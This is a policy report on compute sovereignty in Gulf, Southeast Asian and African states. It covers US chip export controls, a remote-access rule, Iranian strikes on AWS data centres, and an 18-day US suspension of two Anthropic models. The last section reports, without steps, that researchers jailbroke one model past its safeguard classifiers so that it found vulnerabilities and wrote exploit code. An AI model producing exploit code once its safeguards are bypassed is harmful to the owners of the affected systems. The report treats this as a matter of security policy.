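In November 2026 a scandal ended Jensen Huang's leadership of Nvidia, and Gulf governments had to consider how much they had staked on one supplier. Nvidia provides the chips for Stargate UAE, xAI's Saudi site and Humain's newest order. A year earlier the US Commerce Department had authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a few hours after Humain had announced its plan to buy 600,000. The licence therefore covered less than 6 per cent of what Humain wanted. For G42, 35,000 chips would fill about half of the campus's first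 200 MW at most. (Washington has since eased the rules for the UAE.)

Analysts whom Hancock interviewed did not expect the existing deals to collapse. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said that the G42 and Humain contracts rest on agreements between governments, which do not depend on one executive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, pay more attention to who uses the chips, and announce fewer new deals. Gulf governments worry more that the scandal could slow US export approvals.

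A second supplier therefore gives Humain limited protection. Its AMD cluster would help if Nvidia ran short of chips or raised its prices. But AMD is also an American company, and it needs the same government's permission to export its advanced chips.

### Did the war with Iran damage Gulf data centres?

Iranian strikes damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and some customers permanently lost data. AWS's own account is the best evidence for this, because a cloud company has an incentive to play down such losses.

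The first strikes came on 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that AWS said drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE data centres and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

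Bahrain suffered more, losing a second zone in April, which took the whole cloud region offline. In July Iran claimed new missile strikes on two sites, at Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg compared Iran's pictures with independent, lower-resolution European satellite images, which also showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes on Askar on 18 and 21 July and on Zallaq on 24 July. The Bahraini telecoms company Batelco runs the Askar site, which hosts AWS equipment, according to ICT Business.

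AWS said on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. In Bahrain, it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not already moved (Geo News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*). Most customers had moved their data in time.

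Cloud companies protect customers by spreading copies of their data across several zones, but AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, and the damage in Bahrain was more than that design could absorb. Customers there could recover their data only if they had a copy elsewhere, such as in Frankfurt. It is unclear how many had kept their only copy in Bahrain because a law required it. Still, the war has made a data localisation rule that forbids copies abroad look much riskier than one like Kenya's, which requires a copy at home and usually allows another elsewhere.

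The reported damage was to general cloud sites, and Stargate UAE has so far escaped damage. But in April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase would go ahead with added protection, while the rest of the 5 GW would probably be spread across a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

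Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy and probably harder to inspect. American officials checking that chips were still at their licensed locations would have to visit many sites, some holding military data.

### Southeast Asia

Malaysia wants to be the region's data-centre hub, and it already has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, the trade minister said in November 2026. In the first nine months of the year, the government approved 86 data-centre and cloud-computing projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 per cent of all approved investment in the country (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

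Neither figure measures data centres in operation. An approval allows a company to invest, but the company may spend the money over years or never. The 23,500 MW is the most that the sites could draw if they were all full. The grid of peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, peaked at about 20,000 MW in 2024, so most of that demand must still be to come. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign for so much electricity because cheap power secured early can be worth more than the penalty for not using it. The same person said that operators had reserved about half of this capacity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen" under the new American rules. These claims come from one anonymous source, but the incentive is plausible and would inflate the totals even without a change in American policy.

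Much of the Malaysian boom comes from companies that could not build in Singapore and went across the strait to Johor. Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel, and it largely stopped approving data centres between 2019 and 2022. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW on top of the 1,400 MW already in place, and in 2025 it set aside land on Jurong Island for up to 700 MW.

Singapore's National AI Strategy 2.0, published in 2023, puts more weight on developing skills and using AI than on owning computing hardware. As examples, Chatham House cites specialised tools for finance and urban planning, and a partnership with AWS that helps local businesses adopt AI. Singapore accepts foreign ownership of most of its computing.

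Indonesia's national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045 prioritizes health, food security, education, public administration and urban mobility. The telecoms company Indosat rents out Nvidia GPUs through its subsidiary Lintasarta, partly to local developers. In 2024 Microsoft promised $1.7 billion over four years, and in 2025 it opened a cloud region in Indonesia. With more than 280 million people, Indonesia has the largest potential market in the region, but Chatham House finds that gaps in skills and literacy hold back its use of AI.

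Thailand's action plan for 2022 to 2027 also concentrates on skills, infrastructure and use by industry. Most of the largest investors are foreign. AWS opened a Thai cloud region in January 2025 as part of a plan to invest $5 billion over 15 years, and the Thai government approved a $3.8 billion TikTok data-hosting project the same month.

Vietnam relies more on national companies. Its 2021 strategy set a goal of ranking among the top four countries in ASEAN and the top 50 in the world in AI by 2030. The technology company FPT has built an "AI factory", a data centre for training and running models, in a $200 million partnership with Nvidia. In 2025 the military-owned telecoms group Viettel began building a 140 MW data centre near Ho Chi Minh City, which it plans to complete in 2030. These projects fit Vietnam's rule that core data cannot leave the country without approval, because a ministry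 with such data needs a local operator it can trust.

### Africa

African governments set out their common aims in the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Its five focus areas are the benefits of AI, capabilities, risks, investment and cooperation. The first phase, from 2025 to 2026, is for national strategies, governance bodies and fundraising. Member states plan to hold a review in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028, so the strategy would not have produced large clusters by now.

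Africa has a severe shortage of computing power. It has almost a fifth of the world's people, but industry estimates commonly put its share of global data-centre capacity at less than 1 per cent.

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, has the best-known plan to change this. In March 2025 it announced AI factories with Nvidia chips, first in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It intended to install 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by mid-2025 and 12,000 across the continent within three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million. The finished network would have fewer than half as many GPUs as Humain's latest Nvidia order, but it would still make a big difference to a Kenyan start-up or a university in Lagos that now has to rent chips in Europe.

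The largest single proposal in East Africa was a $1 billion package for Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2024. Its centrepiece was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, which G42 would build and Microsoft would use for its Azure cloud. They planned to start with 100 MW and eventually reach 1 GW. The full site would need power equal to more than two-fifths of Kenya's peak demand in 2025, which was about 2,300 MW. It could grow to that size only if Kenya built many new power stations, or if households and factories went short of electricity. The project also shows that a middle power can be a foreign provider, since Kenya would depend on an Emirati builder as well as an American cloud and American chips.

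National plans vary in how much they rely on machines at home:

- **Nigeria** published a draft strategy in 2024 that includes national computing infrastructure. The telecoms group MTN opened a data centre in Lagos in 2025 with a first phase of only 4.5 MW.
- **Rwanda** adopted a policy in 2023 that presents the country as "Africa's AI lab", a place to test and refine applications under responsible rules. That suits a small state with little spare electricity.
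- **South Africa** published a policy framework in 2024. It has the continent's strongest cloud market, and in 2025 Microsoft promised 5.4 billion rand of further investment by the end of 2027.
- **Egypt** launched its second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, with targets of 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies.
- **Kenya** launched a strategy in 2025 that gives data, infrastructure and local research equal prominence.

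None of these governments has committed money on the scale of the Gulf states. Their choices are mostly limited to which foreign or regional companies may build, and on what terms.

### Who controls the machines, and who uses them

One project from each region can be placed on the three levels of compute sovereignty.

| Project | Territory | Provider | Chip maker | Main intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
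| Stargate UAE | UAE | Emirati builder (G42), American operators (OpenAI and Oracle) | Nvidia (US) | American companies; Emirati agencies and firms |
| YTL's AI data centre, Johor | Malaysia | Malaysian (YTL) | Nvidia (US) | Malaysian developers and commercial cloud customers |
| Cassava's AI factory | South Africa | African-founded company with headquarters in London | Nvidia (US) | African companies, governments and researchers |

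The projects differ in which country's law applies to the provider. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL owns and runs its site, so a Malaysian ministry that stores records there deals with a company under Malaysian law. In Abu Dhabi, G42 can decide what it builds and to whom it sells land and power, but the companies that operate the cluster are subject to American law. Cassava has an African founder, staff and market, but its London headquarters also bring it under British jurisdiction. A strict nationality test would count it as foreign, though few of its African customers would.

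The smaller projects mostly serve domestic users. FPT, Indosat and Cassava sell to local companies and public bodies, and the Abu Dhabi government's own Oracle cloud handles government data. The largest projects mostly rent capacity to foreigners: more than half of Humain's new Nvidia capacity, the Nebius contract at Neom, xAI's planned site and much of the capacity in Johor. Foreign tenants make these projects affordable, because no ministry in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur needs hundreds of megawatts. They also bring engineers and tax revenue, and give the superpowers a reason to care about the host's stability.

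A state that hosts data centres for foreign companies has little say over how they are used. Malaysia can set the price of water and electricity for a data centre in Johor and can inspect the building. But the government can't easily know whether a customer there is running a shopping site or training a model unless the operator tells it. A state that wants sovereignty over the AI its citizens use gets more from 5 MW that a local company runs for hospitals and courts than from 500 MW leased to foreign customers. Governments that want growth or standing in Washington may reasonably prefer the 500 MW.

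### Regional models

Developers of local-language models can either train a model from scratch, which gives them full control but is expensive, or continue training an open-weight model on local text. Most have chosen the second option, at least for their larger models.

| Model | Builder | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Trained from scratch |
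| ALLaM | Saudi data and AI authority, now Humain | Meta's Llama 2 for some versions; others from scratch |
| Fanar | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Google's Gemma 2 for one version; another from scratch |
| SEA-LION (version 4) | AI Singapore | Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Sahabat-AI | Indosat and GoTo, Indonesia | Gemma 2 and Llama 3 |
| Typhoon 2 | SCB 10X, Thailand | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
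| N-ATLaS | Awarri and the Nigerian government | Llama 3 |

Falcon shows how far even a well-funded national effort was from the frontier. Its largest version, from 2023, has 180 billion weights, and the institute trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. The total is therefore

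6 × (1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is about 1/26 of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that mark a frontier developer. The institute's later Falcon models are much smaller. The largest in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion weights, because the team stopped pursuing size and aimed for efficiency on modest hardware.

A team that adapts an open-weight model inherits its general ability and adds vocabulary, examples and cultural knowledge. The adapted model can beat a stronger foreign one on Yoruba proverbs or Javanese politeness and still be far worse at programming or long scientific problems. Its general ability also becomes outdated as its base does. N-ATLaS is built on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, so by December 2026 its base was more than two and a half years old. Teams can partly catch up by moving to a newer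 base, as AI Singapore did, but another developer decides when to release that base and whether to keep it free.

Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models much better for public-interest AI than relying on private ones, though still a form of dependence. Developers have also changed which base models they use. SEA-LION began with a model trained from scratch, then moved to American base models and added a Chinese one in 2025. That year an Emirati university, working with G42, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although the UAE had promised Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China. A successor in early 2026 used the university's own base model. Controls on chips do not stop developers from downloading model weights, so a country can run a Chinese model on American hardware.

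The Gulf states could in principle train frontier models, not just adapt existing ones. At roughly 3 kilowatts per GPU, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would power about 64,000 chips, within the range that developers use to train frontier models. An Emirati laboratory could train one there only if OpenAI and Oracle left enough of the cluster free and American export licences allowed it.

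## How do US chip export controls treat these states?

How US chip export controls treat a state depends on where it is on the US government's lists, who owns the data centre and who rents the machines. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Johor has needed a US licence. The same seller can supply an American company's data centre nearby without a licence if it reports the shipments. Sales to most buyers in Kenya or Nigeria need no licence. Saudi Arabia came under the licence rules in 2023, while the UAE has been free of them since July 2026.

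### How US law reaches a chip in Johor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence based on the product, its destination, who will use it and for what.

The product class depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made this the central measure because Nvidia had got round the first controls, from October 2022, by selling Chinese customers fast chips with slower connections between them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs to the most tightly controlled class. Weaker chips can also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. Servers that contain controlled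 chips have their own class, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by installing the chips in a server.

BIS sorts countries into groups, and the 2023 rule required licences for exports to three of them. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, a list of more than 20 that includes China, Libya and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The other two groups contain countries that Washington associates with national security or missile risks, and in 2023 they included Vietnam, Egypt and the Gulf monarchies. The Gulf companies G42 and Humain therefore had to wait for US approval of 35,000 chips each. Malaysia, Singapore, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were in none of the three groups.

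A buyer's nationality can trigger a licence requirement even when the destination does not. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a November 2023 rule that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself is. Exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor therefore needed a licence three years before the controls covered Malaysia as a destination.

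American law applies to a chip that a Taiwanese factory made and a Singaporean dealer sold to a Thai buyer partly because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Every factory that makes advanced chips depends on some American technology, so the rule would also cover an AI chip that a Malaysian company designed itself and had made in Taiwan. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the same technique to chip-making machinery.

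US controls on a chip continue after its first sale. A "reexport" moves the chip from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" changes its owner or use within the same country. Either can need a US licence, whether or not the host state consents.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to replace this patchwork with a system for the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

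- **Eighteen allies and partners**, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a national limit.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau** remained almost entirely cut off.
- **All other countries** needed licences and had a default national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined.

The capped tier included nearly all the states this report discusses: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Gulf monarchies and most of Africa. It also included Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

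Capped countries could get chips beyond their basic allowance in several ways. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a licence exception for small orders, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Companies that met security conditions could become "validated end users" with much higher limits, and a government that signed an arrangement with Washington could double its national cap. A large cloud company from one of the 18 favoured countries could get a single worldwide authorisation, but it could place no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one capped country. These rules gave middle and smaller states some access to chips, but they had to accept American security terms to expand it.

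Many governments objected to being ranked. The European Commission protested at once, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 countries in the top tier. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, records protests from industry and from American partners and allies. In May 2025, just before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS argued, among other things, that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

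The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied. Some asked whether the older license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had also lapsed. It had not, because BIS had suspended only the controls based on destination, as the legal briefing *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

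BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its unused control on the weights of private AI models. It kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The second matters more to host states because it lets Washington add a country to its licence list without first extending its jurisdiction there.

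### The November 2026 rule: five named countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its first main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips may be passed on to buyers who could not lawfully receive them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for the three country groups.

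BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), so it neither promises approval nor presumes refusal.

The five-country duty does not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller files reports. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. The table shows how the rules apply to companies from the three regions.

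| Buyer and site | Does the seller need a licence to ship? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| YTL in Johor | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five |
| AWS in Thailand | No, with reports | American company |
| Humain in Riyadh | Yes | Saudi Arabia's country group |
| Cassava in South Africa | No | Neither the country nor the company is listed |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in any of these places | Yes | Parent company in China |

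In Southeast Asia, the exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. An Indonesian ministry that needs computing power quickly now has a reason to rent it from Microsoft rather than Indosat, whose supplier has to wait for BIS approval. In terms of the three levels of compute sovereignty, the machines stay on Indonesian territory, but their provider is more likely to be American.

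Part of the rule makes it harder for these countries to get their own chip designs manufactured. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to licence requirements. A Malaysian start-up ordering an advanced processor from a Taiwanese factory would find it harder than a German start-up to prove that its chip was not a controlled AI chip.

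### Remote access

The rule's second main change applies in every country. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A customer in Shanghai could lawfully use chips in Johor because the chips stayed there.

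The November 2026 rule controls the chips that make rental possible, but does not declare the rental itself to be an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. Exporters and data centres have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

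Several details make the control hard to avoid:

- **Linked data centres count as one.** The threshold applies across sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator cannot put half of a Chinese customer's chips in Johor and half in Batam, connect them, and count each half separately.
- **Later changes count.** If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and then rents too many to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export.
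- **A small American share is enough.** US rules often ignore foreign products with only a little controlled American content. That allowance does not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign-made server changes nothing.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, could rent chips from a Thai data centre to rank videos without triggering the data-centre control, if the operator filed the necessary reports. ByteDance could not use the same chips to train a chatbot above the threshold without a licence.

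Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, so operators have to prepare their applications before they know whether the comments will change the rule. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains contestable assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. An operator in Johor may worry that applying for a licence will draw attention to its past business.

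### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold covers far fewer chips than its six zeros might suggest, and the number falls as chips improve. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Diffusion Rule's national cap works out at

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

A more current example is the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which Stargate UAE will use. Nvidia rates it at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. (Its 8-bit rate gives only 40,000, but exporters have to use the highest figure.)

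| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in the 12 million threshold | Chips in the old 790 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | about 760 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | about 13,200 |

Nvidia sells GB300 systems in racks of 72, so a data centre reaches the threshold with its third rack. At roughly 3 kilowatts each, 200 GPUs draw 0.6 MW, about an eighth of the first phase of MTN's modest data centre in Lagos. The threshold counts only what a site provides to Chinese and other embargoed customers, so a huge data centre can stay below it by turning those customers away. The rule is less clear on whether to add several small Chinese customers together. Its introduction refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so a cautious operator will combine them.

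The 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington authorised for G42 come to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the cap would have allowed the UAE by default over three years.

BIS argues that the remote-access threshold will make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. A rough calculation suggests that the limit is cautious. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million TPP equals 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second. Training clusters usually achieve well under half of their theoretical speed. At 40 per cent, the sustained rate is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and a model at the 10<sup>26</sup> mark of a frontier developer would take

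10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or more than ten years.

The largest Falcon model, at 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would take about five months to train. With 200 GB300s, both would take longer, because much of that chip's rating comes from its 4-bit speed, which helps less in training. A single site just under the threshold could not produce a frontier model in a useful time.

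The low limit makes more sense as a way to stop a Chinese laboratory from renting a few thousand chips from each of several operators. Splitting rentals is still possible on a small scale, because the threshold applies separately to data centres that are not linked. A company could rent 190 GB300s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at every one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, since the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, but it could run a model to answer users' questions or generate training data. That matters because BIS says the rule is also meant to restrict the use of advanced models for military and intelligence purposes.

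### Nvidia's reported halt

Nvidia reportedly went further than a licence requirement, which lets a seller ship once its application is approved. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that the company had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a Reuters report, partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The FT's three sources did not make clear whether the halt was only temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment.

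Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) carries AFP's version of the story, but AFP also relied on the Financial Times, so the evidence is one newspaper's reporting. The report is plausible because Nvidia had strong reason to be stricter than the law requires. It had just been through an affair over its ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive only on 23 November, days after he resigned.

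Such a halt may matter more to buyers than the text of the rule. A Malaysian company can apply for a licence, appeal to its government or file a comment by January, but it has no such procedure against a supplier that will not ship. It is not yet clear whether Southeast Asian buyers face a delay of some weeks or a longer loss of supply.

### The case for the rule

The US government's main argument is consistency, with BIS (2026) presenting the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. If a Chinese company needs a licence to own 1,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, it makes little sense to let the same company rent them nearby without one. Anyone who accepts the original controls will find this argument hard to answer. The gap in the controls was also probably large. If the former Malaysian project manager's estimate is roughly right, operators reserved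 about half of Malaysia's contracted capacity for Chinese clients.

The argument from consistency does not justify the list of five countries, though, because the remote-access control already applies worldwide. The list needs the separate argument about diversion. A control based on what exporters know fails when a buyer lies or the exporter prefers not to look. A licence requirement lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave, which is easier than finding the chips afterwards. Megaspeed is the obvious example for Singapore, but justifying all five listings would take comparable evidence about each country. A general statement that the risk is higher than normal gives their governments little to respond to.

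The rule is also much narrower than the Diffusion Rule it replaced, which would have put well over 100 countries under licences and caps. The new rule adds five countries, sets no national limit and does not apply to most of Africa.

### The case against it

Critics can object that the rules treat companies unequally. The risk of diversion does not fully explain the exemption for American companies, since servers can be stolen from American-owned buildings too. The government can correctly reply that it has more power over its own companies, but a Malaysian company with an excellent compliance record still has to wait while an American competitor with a poor one does not.

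In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The limit was a TPP of 21,000, which covers the H100 and its successor, the H200. Sales of those chips to Malaysia and China now formally face the same standard of review, although sales to China carry extra conditions. The difference remains large for the newest chips, which are far above the limit.

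The second objection is lost trust. A data centre takes years to plan, and in less than two years Washington announced a worldwide system of caps, dropped it, and then singled out five countries. BIS had objected to the first system because it downgraded friendly states. Under its new rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence duties and a lower status in the export control system. Johnson notes that the Commerce Department issued the rule without prior notice or public comment, so the affected governments had no formal chance to object before it took effect. BIS also stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Foreign ministries may find the next change harder to predict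 if the usual agency is not the one deciding.

Singapore and Malaysia have so far responded with talks and checks on companies, not retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A state that hosts a data centre could therefore face pressure over it from both the United States and China.

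The third objection is that the rule will push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects companies in the region to find it harder and harder to work with both American and Chinese technology until they have to choose. EconoTimes points out that the rule sets tests for particular shipments and uses, and does not require Southeast Asian companies to leave the Chinese market. Both can be right, because a data centre in Johor may lawfully keep Chinese tenants for small jobs, yet decide that checking their ownership and counting their chips costs more than they pay in rent.

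A quick move to Chinese chips is unlikely. American designs dominate the market, most AI software runs best on them, and American restrictions on chip-making machinery limit how many advanced chips China can produce. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei AI chips could risk breaching US rules. But these obstacles are likely to weaken with time, and most of the controls described here, including licence refusals, licence conditions and monthly reports, would not apply to a data centre built on Chinese chips. How many buyers choose Chinese chips will depend partly on how quickly BIS decides applications from companies like YTL.

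## What did the June 2026 suspension of two frontier models show about sovereignty?

In June 2026 the US government extended export controls from the chips that run AI models to the models themselves. For 18 days almost nobody, American or foreign, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Governments that had spent years writing rules about data and servers could see which of those rules would keep a service running if the US government withdrew the model behind it.

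### From release to recall

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks.

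On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a Malaysian engineer working in Texas. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

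The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

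Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but some of the officials involved also came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to New York Times reporting cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. The case for an emergency therefore looks weak, although the government has not published its evidence.

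Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Users in every country got back a slightly more restrictive model, on terms the company had settled with the US government.

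### Can using a model count as an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that certain transactions need a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national.

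Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. That rule does not obviously apply to civilians in countries such as Kenya, and the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

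Even if the models are controlled technology, answering a user's question may not be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user only sends and receives text, and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, in line with its older view that renting out computing power is not an export.

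The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training their own model on them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled software, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not be trusted, which was the point in dispute.

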